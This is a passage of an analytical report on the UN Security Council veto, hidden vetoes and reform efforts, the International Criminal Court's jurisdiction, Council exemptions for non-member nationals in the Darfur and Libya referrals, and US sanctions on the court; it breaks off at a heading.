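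The vetoing governments all gave reasons. China and Russia held that Myanmar and Zimbabwe were internal matters that did not threaten international peace, and South Africa voted with them both times. Russia argued that the Syria drafts blamed only one side and could lead to the overthrow of the government, as had just happened in Libya. It had a point about Libya, where the Council had authorised force in March 2011 to protect civilians and NATO had then helped rebels topple Muammar Gaddafi. But that precedent can't explain a veto on keeping a border crossing open for food. The United States objected that the Gaza ceasefire drafts would help Hamas or did not make a ceasefire depend on the release of hostages. Russia claimed that the Sudan draft disregarded the country's sovereignty.

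Russia repeatedly used its veto on behalf of Syria, and the United States did the same for Israel. Each also armed the government it shielded. Syria and Israel could carry on without the Council's approval, so they needed only a single vote to keep it from acting.

### The hidden veto

Neither SCProcedure's table nor the *Security Council* veto list from the UN's Dag Hammarskjöld Library records a veto on Rwanda. The UN had about 2,500 peacekeepers there when the genocide began in April 1994. Two weeks later the Council voted unanimously to cut them to 270.

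Governments often drop or weaken a draft resolution because they expect a permanent member to veto it. Diplomats call this a hidden or pocket veto. Security Council Report cites Rwanda, Sri Lanka and Sudan as places where a threatened veto, whether explicit or implied, prevented meaningful action against atrocities. Rwanda seems the weakest example. Hardly any government wanted to send troops, so nobody needed to threaten a veto, and the Council's unanimous vote seems to reflect indifference more than a wish to protect the perpetrators.

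Counts miss hidden vetoes because a draft usually leaves a public record only if its sponsors circulate it as a Council document. They mostly do that when they expect it to pass. Permanent members make veto threats in closed meetings or private conversations, and diplomats may later disagree about whether there was a threat. Security Council Report's *In Hindsight* (2026) proposes that a think tank or university regularly interview Council members and record each threat, who made it, how they made it, and what the draft contained.

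The changes sponsors make to a draft before a vote are sometimes visible. In April 2026 Bahrain put forward a draft on reopening the Strait of Hormuz, which Iran was blockading. Gulf states had wanted it to authorize force. The sponsors had already removed that provision, according to Agence France-Presse's *Russia, China veto UN resolution on reopening Strait of Hormuz* (2026), but Russia and China vetoed the weaker version anyway. Veto statistics count this draft but not the stronger version, which never came to a vote.

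Hidden vetoes also make the trend in vetoes harder to interpret. Sievers and Daws think some Council members have become less willing to hide their divisions from the public. If so, part of the rise since 2015 comes from sponsors forcing votes on drafts they would once have quietly dropped. A state can also block many drafts while casting few vetoes if other members believe its threats.

### Would the blocked drafts have saved lives?

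Fighting has continued even when the Council did pass similar resolutions. On 25 March 2024, three days after Russia and China had vetoed the American draft on Gaza, the United States abstained on a different draft and the Council demanded a ceasefire for Ramadan, but the fighting went on. That June, Russia abstained and the Council demanded that the Rapid Support Forces, the paramilitary group at war with Sudan's army, end their siege of the city of El Fasher. The group continued the siege for another 16 months, took the city and, according to UN officials, killed large numbers of civilians there.

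A demand with no penalty attached rarely stops an army that thinks it is winning. The Sudan draft of November 2024 and the text of the Gaza ceasefire drafts would probably have changed little. An American vote for one of the Gaza drafts might have mattered more, because Israel would have seen that its main arms supplier was losing patience, but the United States could have shown this without the Council.

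A veto has a more direct effect when the draft would have given someone a task or permission to act. From 2014 the Council let UN convoys enter rebel-held parts of Syria through four border crossings without the government's consent. After the vetoes of December 2019 and July 2020, only one crossing remained. One of the closed crossings, on the Iraqi border, had been a route for medical supplies to the north-east. The connection between the vetoes and deaths is direct, though the number of deaths is hard to estimate. Another Russian veto ended the arrangement in July 2023, and aid through the main crossing then required the Syrian government's permission.

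The investigators whom Russia shut down in November 2017 had just blamed the Syrian government for a sarin attack that killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun. Syria denied it, and Russia rejected the investigators' methods. Russia vetoed three attempts in less than a month to extend their mandate. The following June, the states that belong to the treaty banning chemical weapons voted to let the treaty's own agency identify the culprits. Russia voted against the measure but could not veto it.

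The evidence on sanctions is mixed. Two months after the Zimbabwe veto, Mugabe and the opposition signed a power-sharing deal brokered by South Africa, and the violence subsided. South Africa had argued that sanctions would hinder those talks, and it may have been right. The Council had most to gain from passing the early drafts on Syria, because the war had killed a few thousand people by the first veto in October 2011 and more than 250,000 by August 2015. A threat of sanctions backed by Russia would have worried Bashar al-Assad, Syria's president, because of Russia's backing, and a Russian government willing to give it could have pressed him privately. In such cases the veto mostly shows that a patron has decided to stand by its client, and abolishing the veto would not change that decision.

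### Kosovo and the case for the veto

The most serious defence of the veto is that it keeps the UN from going to war with a great power. The Korean War gives this some support. In June 1950 the Soviet Union was boycotting the Council over who should hold China's seat, so it couldn't veto resolutions backing the use of force against North Korea. By the end of October American troops under the UN flag were fighting Chinese troops, and Soviet pilots soon secretly joined the Chinese side. But the United States had started sending forces before the Council called for them, so a Soviet veto might not have prevented any of this.

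Kosovo in 1999 is the best-known case of governments bypassing the veto. Kosovo was then a province of Serbia with a mostly Albanian population. In 1998 Serbian forces fighting an Albanian insurgency drove hundreds of thousands of people from their homes. The Council demanded a ceasefire, but NATO governments never proposed a resolution authorising force, because they expected Russia and possibly China to veto it. On 24 March 1999 they began bombing without the Council's authorisation. Two days later Russia asked the Council to demand a halt and lost the vote 12 to 3.

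The bombing did not protect people at first. Serbian forces expelled more than 800,000 Albanians, most of them after the bombing began. In June the Yugoslav president, Slobodan Milošević, agreed to withdraw. The Council then authorised a NATO-led peacekeeping force, with China abstaining, and most of the refugees were home within weeks. In 2000 an independent commission led by the South African judge Richard Goldstone and the Swedish politician Carl Tham concluded that the intervention had been illegal but legitimate.

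It also produced the kind of incident that the veto was supposed to prevent. Russia was weaker than it had been for generations, but on 12 June its troops reached the airport at Pristina, Kosovo's capital, before NATO's did. Wesley Clark, the American general commanding NATO's forces, wanted to block the runways. Michael Jackson, the British general on the ground, refused and reportedly told Clark that he would not start the Third World War for him.

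The threat of a veto stopped the Security Council from authorizing force in Kosovo, but NATO was strong enough to bomb Yugoslavia without the Council's approval. Few states can do this, and they can do it only against much weaker opponents, which is why NATO has not attacked Russia over Ukraine. States that bypass the veto also can't control who follows their example. In March 2014 Vladimir Putin cited Kosovo to justify annexing Crimea, although there had been no campaign of killing and expulsion there comparable to the one in Kosovo.

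The defence is persuasive for drafts that would authorise force against a permanent member, or against a government it might fight for. Even in those cases, nuclear weapons probably do more than Article 27(3) to prevent war between the great powers. The defence fails for most of the drafts in the table. No great power would have gone to war over food convoys, or over calling Srebrenica a genocide, which two international courts had already done. Russia also argues that the veto pushes Council members to compromise. Within days of Russia's July 2022 veto on aid to Syria, the Council did reach a compromise, renewing the aid for six months, as Russia wanted, instead of a year.

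### Attempts to restrain the veto

After Kosovo, some governments concluded that the Council had to find a way to act before others gave up on it. In 2001 a commission set up by Canada asked the permanent members not to veto interventions to protect people unless their "vital state interests" were involved. When heads of government accepted a responsibility to protect populations in 2005, they left out any mention of the veto, reportedly under pressure from China, Russia and the United States. Five small states asked the General Assembly to call for restraint in 2012, but withdrew their draft after the permanent members opposed it.

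Two voluntary pledges followed in 2015. France, which had been working on the idea since late 1999, joined Mexico in proposing that the permanent members jointly agree not to use the veto in cases of mass atrocity. The proposal now has the support of 107 states, but no permanent member other than France supports it. Governments that join a separate code of conduct, drawn up by a group of small and medium-sized states, pledge not to vote against credible draft resolutions meant to prevent or end atrocity crimes, whether or not they have a veto. The United Kingdom made the word "credible" a condition of joining. The code has the support of 130 member states. The United Kingdom and France are the only permanent members to have joined so far, and neither has cast a veto since 1989.

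In April 2022, two months after Russia invaded Ukraine, the General Assembly decided to meet within ten working days of any veto, unless it was already holding an emergency session on the subject. Liechtenstein led the effort, and France, the United Kingdom and the United States were among the sponsors. States that cast vetoes do not have to explain themselves, but by March 2026 all of them had chosen to speak. At the debate on the Iran veto, the Assembly's president, Khalilur Rahman, conceded that the procedure "cannot substitute" for effective action by the Council (Global Issues, *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran*, 2026). There is little sign that the procedure deters vetoes. Sievers and Daws count 17 blocked drafts between its adoption and September 2025, or about five a year, which is more than before. The wars in Ukraine, Gaza and Sudan gave permanent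 members more to disagree about in those years, so the debates may have had some effect even though vetoes became more frequent.

The Assembly can also take up the matter itself. Under the Uniting for Peace procedure of 1950, nine Council members can send it a deadlocked issue, and no veto applies, but the Assembly's resolutions are only recommendations. The procedure worked best in 1956, after France and the United Kingdom vetoed calls to end Israel's attack on Egypt, which they were joining. The Assembly created the UN's first armed peacekeeping force, and the British and French left Egypt, largely because the United States refused to support the pound until they agreed to go. Since 2022 the Assembly has recommended a register of war damage in Ukraine, which the Council of Europe then set up, and has repeatedly demanded a ceasefire in Gaza. In December 2016, without using the special procedure,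 it created a body to collect evidence of crimes in Syria for future trials. *Beyond the Veto* (Gaston, 2026) points to precedents the Assembly could now use in response to the end of the Western Sahara mission.

Article 27(3) requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on settling it peacefully, a limit on the veto that states have mostly forgotten. Members followed this rule eight times between 1946 and 1951, but the legal scholar Enrico Milano found 16 breaches between 1952 and 1990. When Russia vetoed a draft on Crimea in 2014, the other permanent members kept quiet about the rule, perhaps because it could apply to them next. Since 2022 many smaller states have called for reviving it, and in March 2026 Liechtenstein and 13 others circulated a draft Assembly resolution defining "party to a dispute".

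The rule would be useful against a state that vetoes criticism of its own invasion. It does not cover sanctions or the use of force, and it may not stop a patron from protecting a client. *The Judge Who Armed the War* (Bhattacharjee 2026) links the rule to Russia's veto on Sudan, but the war there is between two Sudanese forces, so the rule would apply only if "party" included their foreign backers.

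Jennifer Trahan, an American law professor, goes furthest, arguing that existing law already forbids some vetoes. The Council gets its powers from the Charter and must respect the Charter's purposes, and the permanent members have promised in the Genocide Convention to prevent genocide. It is hard to say that a state keeps that promise when it blocks the Council from stopping a genocide. Sceptics reply that governments carefully worded the 2005 commitment to avoid creating a legal duty for the Council to act. Trahan's argument seems strongest for genocide, because all five permanent members have joined a treaty that requires them to prevent it. It is weaker for crimes against humanity, which have no such treaty in force.

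Trahan suggests that the General Assembly ask the ICJ for an advisory opinion, and Slovenia's president, Nataša Pirc Musar, backed the idea in September 2025. An opinion in Trahan's favour would make a veto more embarrassing to cast. But it would not be binding, and no court has the power to strike out a vote, so a vetoed draft resolution would still fail.

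## What the International Criminal Court can reach, and the exemptions written for non-members

When a government outside the ICC kills its own people at home, the court can usually act only if the Security Council refers the situation to it. Permanent members can therefore veto these referrals, as they do resolutions on ceasefires and sanctions. Three of the permanent members, China, Russia and the United States, have not joined the court. Between 2002 and 2011 the Council also included exemptions for people from non-member states in five resolutions, mainly because the United States insisted.

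### Territory or nationality

Under Articles 12 and 13 of the Rome Statute, the court can try someone if the alleged crime took place on a member's territory or the suspect is a member's national.

| | Crime on a member's territory | Crime on a non-member's territory |
|---|---|---|
| **Suspect from a member** | Yes. Rodrigo Duterte, accused over killings in the Philippines' war on drugs | Yes. British soldiers accused of abusing prisoners in Iraq |
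| **Suspect from a non-member** | Yes. US personnel accused of torture in Afghanistan | Only by referral or consent. Omar al-Bashir of Sudan, accused over Darfur |

Jurisdiction does not guarantee a trial. The prosecutor found reason to believe that British soldiers had killed and abused Iraqi detainees, but ended her inquiry in December 2020 because she could not show that Britain was shielding them from its own courts.

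Governments cannot escape the court's jurisdiction over past crimes by withdrawing. Duterte took the Philippines out of the court in 2019, yet in 2026 he was in detention in The Hague awaiting trial (Quell, 2026, *As Trump squeezes the International Criminal Court, more countries are leaving*). Seven of the 125 members (Burkina Faso, Chad, Mali, Nauru, Niger, Tajikistan and Venezuela) had begun the one-year withdrawal process by late November 2026, according to The Express Tribune's *Tajikistan becomes fourth country to withdraw from ICC since US diplomatic push* (2026). Once they are out, any new crimes their forces commit at home will fall into the bottom right cell of the grid.

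The United States objects most to the court's power to try Americans for crimes committed in a member country, since the US government never agreed to it. The court's defenders answer that any country may try a foreigner for a crime on its soil, so a member that lets the ICC do it is only passing on a power it already has. That argument is good for soldiers and interrogators but works less well for a serving president, whom personal immunity protects from the other country's courts.

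The court can reach crimes committed by a non-member's nationals on a non-member's territory in two ways. The Security Council can refer the situation to the court, or the state where the crime took place or the suspect's own state can accept the court's jurisdiction by a declaration. Ukraine made such declarations in 2014 and 2015, before joining the court in 2025, which allowed the court to issue a warrant for Vladimir Putin in 2023. But when a government attacks its own population, the suspects usually run the state that would have to consent.

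More than half of the world's people live in countries that have not joined the International Criminal Court. President Clinton signed the court's founding treaty, the Rome Statute, on 31 December 2000, the last day it was open for signature, and the Bush administration announced in May 2002 that the United States would not ratify the treaty. Russia signed but withdrew its signature in 2016. China and India never signed. France and the United Kingdom are members, although France used a transitional clause to keep its nationals' war crimes outside the court's jurisdiction until 2008.

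### Deportation from Myanmar

In August 2017 Myanmar's army began an operation that drove more than 700,000 Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, into Bangladesh. Myanmar is not a member of the court, and China was unlikely to allow a Security Council referral. In April 2018 the prosecutor, Fatou Bensouda, asked the judges whether Bangladesh's membership was enough to give the court jurisdiction over deportation.

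Her argument depended on the definition of deportation, which means forcing people across a border and so is not complete until they reach the other side. That September, a majority of the judges agreed with her. According to the International Criminal Court's *ICC Pre-Trial Chamber I rules that the Court may exercise jurisdiction* (2018), the prosecutor accepted that the violence had happened in Myanmar. But the Rohingya had crossed into Bangladesh, and the judges held that the court has jurisdiction if at least one element of a crime occurs on a member's territory. Judge Marc Perrin de Brichambaut dissented because he thought it was too early to rule on jurisdiction.

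The judges added that the same reasoning could cover other crimes with a cross-border element. The United Nations' *Statement by the UN Special Adviser on the Prevention of Genocide* (2018) welcomed this point. Persecution is one example, if soldiers drove people out because of their ethnicity or religion. Myanmar rejected the ruling, but the judges authorised an investigation in 2019. In November 2024 the prosecutor asked for an arrest warrant for Min Aung Hlaing, the head of the army.

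Under the ruling, the court can try a commander for driving villagers over the border but not for murdering neighbours who never crossed it, although prosecutors can use the murders to show why the others fled. In 2020, lawyers for Uyghur exiles made a similar argument against China, alleging that Chinese agents had forced Uyghurs back to China from Tajikistan and Cambodia, both members of the court. The prosecutor declined to proceed that December, because what had happened in those two countries did not appear to amount to deportation.

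### Aggression

States wrote a much narrower rule for aggression. Article 15 *bis*, agreed in 2010, bars the court from trying a non-member's nationals for aggression, even if they attacked a member. It also bars cases about aggression on a non-member's territory. The court can investigate how Russian forces have fought in Ukraine, but not the decision to invade.

The exception is a Security Council referral, which Russia would veto. France and the United Kingdom are also protected. They have not ratified the aggression amendments, and in 2017 they persuaded the other members to declare that the court has no jurisdiction over the nationals of members that have not ratified them. So the leaders of all five permanent members are safe from an aggression charge at the ICC unless their own governments agree to it. Members discussed a broader rule in July 2025 and put off the decision until 2029.

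### The fight over peacekeepers

In the weeks before the Rome Statute came into force on 1 July 2002, the Bush administration threatened to block UN peacekeeping missions unless the Security Council gave American personnel immunity. *Compilation of Documents on UN Security Council Resolutions 1422 / 1487* (2004), by the Coalition for the International Criminal Court, an alliance of groups that support the court, records the dispute day by day. The United States first sought immunity in May, over East Timor, and backed down. In June it proposed that only peacekeepers' own countries be able to arrest or prosecute them. On 30 June it vetoed the renewal of the UN mission in Bosnia, which thirteen Council members had supported, and suggested it might stop paying its quarter of the peacekeeping budget.

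American peacekeepers faced almost no risk from the court. The coalition reviewed the UN's missions and found that each one had no Americans, or was in a country that had not joined the court, or was in a place where the Yugoslavia tribunal had first claim on any case. *Authority of the Security Council to Exempt Peacekeepers from International Criminal Court*, a briefing published by the American Society of International Law, suggests that Washington may have been thinking of operations that the Council authorises but the UN does not run, such as the one in Afghanistan.

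The legal argument was about Article 16 of the Rome Statute, which lets the Security Council defer a case for twelve months at a time. When states negotiated the statute, the United States wanted the court to need the Council's permission for each case, which would have let any permanent member veto a prosecution. Article 16 was the compromise. The court can proceed without permission, and a permanent member that wants a prosecution to continue can veto the renewal of a deferral.

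An American draft of 3 July would have reversed this. The deferral would have renewed automatically each year unless the Council voted to end it, and the United States could have vetoed any such vote. Kofi Annan, the UN secretary-general, wrote to the US secretary of state, Colin Powell, that the proposal "flies in the face of treaty law". The United States dropped the automatic renewal, and on 12 July the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1422, asking the court to refrain for a year from pursuing personnel from non-members over UN operations. The Council also said it intended to renew the request for as long as necessary. It extended the Bosnia mission the same day.

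Article 16 does not clearly forbid a deferral for a whole category of people before anyone has accused them of anything. But ASIL points out that nearly every state that spoke at a public Council meeting on 10 July rejected the American reading. Several governments that voted for the resolution two days later seem to have been trying to save the peacekeeping missions, not endorsing the resolution as lawful.

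The Council renewed the deferral in June 2003 as Resolution 1487, by 12 votes to none, with France, Germany and Syria abstaining. According to the United Nations' *Repertoire of the Practice of the Security Council*, Annan said that Article 16 was meant for particular situations, and that any accused peacekeeper's own government would investigate, which would keep the case out of the ICC anyway. He also claimed that no one on a UN mission had ever come near committing such crimes. This was too favourable, since Canadian soldiers in a force the Council had authorised had tortured a Somali teenager to death in 1993. The American representative replied that a treaty binds only states that consent to it, and that the court was not the law, so exempting people from it did not put them above the law.

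Seven weeks later the United States obtained a stronger exemption. On 1 August 2003, ten days before Charles Taylor left Liberia, Resolution 1497 authorised a multinational force there. It gave non-members "exclusive jurisdiction" over their own personnel in that force and in the UN mission that would follow. The exemption had no time limit, so it did not need renewal votes. It also excluded the courts of Liberia and every other country, not only the ICC. France, Germany and Mexico abstained.

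The general deferral ended in 2004. That spring the press published photographs of American soldiers abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq. When the United States asked for a third year, it had only five firm votes of the nine it needed, as the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Ends Bid to Exempt Troops From Global Court* reported. China's ambassador, Wang Guangya, said his government was under pressure not to give the United States "a blank check". Annan spoke against the draft, and Spain's ambassador said this had influenced the Council. American officials pointed out that the Abu Ghraib cases could never have reached the ICC, because neither Iraq nor the United States was a member, but they withdrew the draft on 23 June.

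The United States still had other ways to protect its personnel. By then about 90 governments had signed agreements not to hand Americans over to the court, and the United States could ask for a clause like the Liberian one whenever the Security Council authorised a new mission.

### Paragraph 6

The next such clause came in the referral of Darfur, in western Sudan, where the government and allied militias known as the Janjaweed had been attacking villages since 2003 in a war against rebels. A UN commission of inquiry recommended in January 2005 that the Council refer Darfur to the ICC. Sudan was not a member, and Human Rights Watch noted that only a referral could give the court jurisdiction. The United States had called the killing in Darfur genocide but wanted a new tribunal in Africa instead.

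On 31 March 2005 the Council adopted Resolution 1593, its first referral of a situation to the court, by 11 votes to none, with Algeria, Brazil, China and the United States abstaining. The resolution's sixth paragraph repeated the Liberian exemption with small changes, and the Council used nearly the same words for Libya six years later.

| Resolution | Who is exempt | For which acts | Who can still try them | How long |
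|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1422 (2002) and 1487 (2003) | Officials and personnel of non-members that contribute to a mission | Those relating to any operation the UN sets up or authorises | Any court except the ICC | 12 months each |
| 1497 (2003), Liberia | Officials and personnel of non-members that contribute to the force | Those relating to the multinational force or the later UN force | Only their own state | No limit |
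| 1593 (2005), Darfur | Nationals, officials and personnel of contributing non-members other than Sudan | Those relating to Council or African Union operations in Sudan | Only their own state | No limit |
| 1970 (2011), Libya | Nationals, officials and personnel of any non-member other than Libya | Those relating to Council operations in Libya | Only their own state | No limit |

From 2003 onwards, the person's own state could waive the exemption.

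Paragraph 6 protects American or Chinese citizens in Sudan or Libya only for acts related to an operation that the Council or, in Sudan, the African Union has approved. An American mercenary who fought for Muammar Gaddafi would therefore have been within the court's reach. On the same reading, the Russian mercenaries who fought in Libya from 2019 were also within its reach.

The Rome Statute provides for the UN to help pay for cases that the Council refers, but another paragraph of Resolution 1593 ruled this out. It left the cost of a large and dangerous investigation to the court's members, then 98 countries, and to voluntary contributors. In the record of the UN Security Council's *5158th meeting* (2005), the American representative, Anne Patterson, called the principle that the UN would not pay "extremely important" and warned that the United States might withhold funds from any organisation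 that tried to go back on it.

The resolution also required Sudan and the other parties to the Darfur conflict to cooperate with the court, but only urged everyone else to do so. The Council could have obliged all UN members to arrest suspects, as it had for the Yugoslavia and Rwanda tribunals.

Several members disliked what they had just voted for. The Philippine ambassador said that paragraph 6 was killing the court's credibility, "softly, perhaps, but killing it nevertheless". Denmark insisted that the clause left universal jurisdiction intact, which is hard to reconcile with the word "exclusive". Brazil favoured a referral but abstained because of the exemption. China also abstained, but because it objected to any prosecution without Sudan's consent.

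Neither Sudan nor the United States had joined the court, yet the Council referred Sudanese to it and exempted Americans. Sudan's ambassador, Elfatih Erwa, said that if the resolution meant nobody would enjoy impunity, the Council should add "Except if he belongs to a certain category of States". He was defending a government responsible for mass killing, and his claim that Sudanese courts were dealing with it was not credible, but his complaint about unequal treatment was accurate. The United States' legal answer was that every UN member has accepted the Council's authority in the Charter, so the Council can bind a state that never joined the ICC. But only the five permanent members can veto such a decision. In practice, the American principle that the court needs a state's consent would give that right only to those five, and other states would depend on one of them to block a referral.

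### Libya and Syria

The Council referred Libya in Resolution 1970 on 26 February 2011, eleven days after protests against Gaddafi began. This time the vote was unanimous, so China, India, Russia and the United States all supported sending a non-member's leaders to a court they had refused to join. The resolution again barred the use of UN money.

At that point there was no operation in Libya for paragraph 6 to cover, but it came to apply to the NATO-led bombing campaign that the Council authorised in March. The ICC had jurisdiction over British and French pilots, but American pilots in the same campaign were exempt. A UN commission later found that NATO strikes had killed 60 civilians. The prosecutor saw no evidence that NATO had targeted civilians and did not open a case over the strikes, so the exemption was never used.

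On 22 May 2014 France asked the UN Security Council to refer the situation in Syria to the International Criminal Court. The draft resolution exempted personnel from states outside the court, other than Syria, from prosecution over Council-approved operations. It also ruled out UN funding for the costs of the referral, and described the conflict in terms reportedly meant to keep Israel's occupation of the Golan Heights out of the case. The United States was among the 13 Council members that voted in favour, but China and Russia vetoed the draft.

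Russia argued that a referral would obstruct peace talks and that the Libyan one had worsened the war there. Its ambassador, Vitaly Churkin, mocked the United States for supporting the court while insisting on an exemption from it. The drafters had included the exemption to win over Washington, which it did. It offered nothing to Russia, which wanted to protect the Syrian government rather than its own soldiers. Syria could have accepted the court's jurisdiction by declaration, but Bashar al-Assad would never have done so.

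### What the referrals produced

In March 2009 the ICC issued its first warrant for a sitting head of state, Sudan's president Omar al-Bashir, on counts of war crimes and crimes against humanity. The judges added genocide in 2010. The African Union asked the Council for a deferral, arguing that the warrant endangered peace efforts. The Council did not grant one, and in July 2009 the African Union told its members not to cooperate in arresting Bashir.

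Al-Bashir kept travelling. China and Russia received him, and as non-members they had no duty to arrest him. Chad, Kenya, Malawi, Uganda and Jordan did have that duty, but they did not arrest him either. In June 2015 he attended an African Union summit in Johannesburg. A South African court ordered the government to keep him in the country while it heard an application for his arrest, but he flew out from a military air base before the hearing ended. The government argued that he had immunity as a head of state, but South Africa's Supreme Court of Appeal ruled in 2016 that the failure to arrest him had been unlawful.

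Under the Rome Statute, the judges can report uncooperative states to the Security Council when the Council has referred the situation. They sent the Council more than ten such findings over Darfur. The Council had issued a statement in June 2008 urging Sudan to cooperate, but it took no action on any of the findings about al-Bashir. In December 2014 Bensouda told the Council that she was suspending active investigations in Darfur because the Council had done so little to secure arrests.

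The ICC's appeals judges settled the immunity question in May 2019, ruling in a case about Jordan that heads of state have no immunity before an international court and that members must arrest them when the court asks. By then it was too late to catch al-Bashir abroad, because Sudan's army had overthrown and jailed him the month before. The new authorities talked about handing him over but had not done so when another war began in 2023.

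The Darfur referral did lead to one conviction. Ali Muhammad Ali Abd-Al-Rahman, a Janjaweed commander also known as Ali Kushayb, surrendered in the Central African Republic in 2020. On 6 October 2025 the judges found him guilty on 27 counts of war crimes and crimes against humanity committed in 2003 and 2004, and that December they sentenced him to 20 years. The verdict came more than twenty years after UN investigators started collecting evidence of those crimes. Three weeks after the verdict, the Rapid Support Forces, which had grown out of the Janjaweed, captured El Fasher.

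The Libya referral has produced even less. The court issued warrants in June 2011 for Gaddafi, his son Saif al-Islam and his intelligence chief, Abdullah al-Senussi. Rebels killed Gaddafi that October. The judges allowed Libya to try al-Senussi itself. Saif al-Islam never reached The Hague and was shot dead in Libya in February 2026. In January 2025 Italian police arrested Osama Njeem on the court's warrant for alleged murder and torture in a Tripoli prison. An Italian court released him on procedural grounds, and the government flew him home on a state aircraft, much as Ghana had done for Taylor. Italian ministers said that the warrant contained errors and that he was too dangerous to remain free in Italy. The first Libya suspect to arrive in The Hague was Khaled El Hishri, whom Germany handed over in December 2025, almost fifteen years after the referral.

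### Were the exemptions lawful, and were they worth it?

Kevin Jon Heller, a scholar of international criminal law, argued in Opinio Juris' *Can the Security Council Define the Limits of a "Situation"?*, the day after the Libyan referral, that the ICC should ignore paragraph 6. He pointed out that the Rome Statute lets the Council refer a "situation", not selected suspects. Its drafters chose that word so that nobody could use a referral to target one side while protecting the other. If the Council wants to stop a particular prosecution, it can ask for a deferral.

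The lawyers who replied to his post raised difficulties with this. The exemption, written for American soldiers, may have been a condition of the Council's consent. If so, a court that struck it out might have to reject the whole referral, and Gaddafi would go free. A second difficulty is Article 103 of the UN Charter, under which a state's duties to the UN override its other treaties. The ICC is not a UN member, but all its members are, and since they have no right to disregard the Council themselves, they probably could not give the court one. Dov Jacobs, a legal scholar, thought the clause was irrelevant rather than unlawful, because the Rome Statute sets no conditions for a valid referral.

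Heller has the better reading of the Rome Statute. The drafters did not intend a referral to exclude one group of potential suspects in advance, and Jacobs's view would allow the Council to refer a single named enemy. But the judges have never had to rule on whether paragraph 6 binds them, because no prosecutor has tried to charge anyone it protects. Abd-Al-Rahman's lawyers challenged the Darfur referral on other grounds in 2021 and lost.

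Defenders of the exemptions say that without them there would have been no referral. For Darfur this is probably true. Patterson told the Council that the United States did not oppose the resolution partly because it protected Americans, and Human Rights Watch, which called the exemption "offensive", accepted that its purpose was to avoid an American veto. Greece's ambassador said that a text with exceptions was better than leaving the crimes unpunished. But the United States had backed down over East Timor in 2002 and over the general deferral in 2004, and a veto would have embarrassed a government that had just accused Sudan of genocide. The sponsors might have been able to refuse the exemption without provoking a veto, but they would have risked the only available route to a trial.

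The case is weaker for Libya because the United States wanted that referral and voted for it. By then the exemption had become standard wording, and nobody was willing to delay a resolution over it.

The exemptions made the court look like an instrument of the powerful, and governments that did not want to arrest al-Bashir exploited that. But less noticed parts of the resolutions probably did more damage to the cases. Nobody is known to have escaped trial because of the exemptions in paragraph 6. China and Russia, however, could host al-Bashir without breaching Resolution 1593, because the Council had only urged other states to help. The prosecutor also had to pursue him without UN funding.

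## Pressure on international courts and the states that support them

The Security Council's exemptions protected Americans only on particular missions. To protect them everywhere else, the Bush administration and Congress set out in 2002 to penalize other governments for helping the ICC. The United States has since imposed sanctions on the court's staff, and in October 2026 it imposed them on the court itself. Russia has prosecuted the court's judges.

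### Promises not to hand over Americans

President Bush signed the American Service-Members' Protection Act on 2 August 2002, a month after the Rome Statute came into force. The law stops American courts and agencies from cooperating with the ICC. It also lets the president use "all means necessary and appropriate" to free any American the court detains, though no president has used that power. Critics called the law the Hague Invasion Act because the court's cells are in the Netherlands.

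The part about aid mattered more. From July 2003, a country that joined the court lost American military aid unless it was a NATO member or another close ally, received a presidential waiver, or signed an agreement not to surrender Americans to the court. In December 2004 Congress put some economic aid at risk too.

American lawyers based the agreements on Article 98 of the Rome Statute. Under that article, the court may not ask a government for a suspect if handing the person over would break an agreement that requires the consent of the "sending State". The European Union read the article as covering only people a government sends abroad on official business, such as troops stationed in an allied country. The American text covered all US citizens, including tourists, and often foreign contractors.

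More than 100 governments eventually signed the agreements, including over 40 members of the court, though many parliaments never ratified them. More than 50 governments publicly refused to sign. On 1 July 2003 the United States suspended military aid to 35 countries. The suspended aid totalled only about $50 million, and Brazil and South Africa kept refusing to sign, as Kenya did after it joined the court in 2005. Colombia stood to lose far more in the 2004 budget and signed in September 2003.

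The cuts also hurt the United States. Its commanders complained of losing contact with Latin American officers who would normally have trained with them, and in 2006 Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice compared the effect to "shooting ourselves in the foot". Congress repealed the ban on military aid in 2008. Nobody has tested the agreements, because the court has never publicly sought an American's arrest.

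### From one official to the whole court

In June 2020, while the International Criminal Court was investigating alleged torture by Americans in Afghanistan, President Trump issued Executive Order 13928. The order let the secretary of state impose sanctions on foreigners who had helped the court investigate citizens of the United States or its allies, as a contributor to ICC Forum's *The U.S. Sanctions Question* explains. That September the administration sanctioned the prosecutor, Fatou Bensouda, and one of her senior colleagues. President Biden revoked the order in April 2021 but maintained the American objection to the court's jurisdiction.

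In November 2024 judges at the International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and its former defence minister, Yoav Gallant, over alleged war crimes and crimes against humanity in Gaza. Israel denies the allegations and says the court has no jurisdiction. Trump, back in office, responded on 6 February 2025 with Executive Order 14203, *Imposing Sanctions on the International Criminal Court* (White House, 2025). The order rests on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president freeze foreigners' property after declaring a national emergency.

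| Date | Added to the sanctions list | Reason the United States gave |
|---|---|---|
| Feb 2025 | Karim Khan, then the prosecutor | The case against Israeli leaders |
| June 2025 | Four judges | Rulings on Afghanistan or on the Israeli warrants |
| July 2025 | Francesca Albanese, a UN expert on the Palestinian territories | Working with the court against Americans and Israelis |
| Aug 2025 | Two judges and two deputy prosecutors | The same two investigations |
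| Sept 2025 | Three Palestinian human rights groups | Helping the court investigate Israelis |
| Dec 2025 | Two judges | Taking part in the Israeli case, including a vote against Israel's appeal |
| Aug 2026 | Tomoko Akane, the court's president, and a senior trial lawyer | The court's alleged abuses of power |
| 9 Oct 2026 | The court itself | Claiming jurisdiction over Americans and Israelis |

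Several of these sanctions punished judges for particular rulings. The State Department sanctioned the Canadian judge Kimberly Prost for voting to authorise the Afghanistan investigation, according to Axios' *Trump administration imposes fresh sanctions on ICC officials* (2025). On 15 December 2025 the court ruled against an Israeli appeal. Three days later, in *Sanctioning ICC Judges Directly Engaged in the Illegitimate Targeting of Israel* (2025), Rubio announced sanctions on two judges, citing their votes with the majority. By August 2026 half of the court's 18 judges were under sanctions, according to the Philippine columnist Joel Ruiz Butuyan.

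### What a listing does

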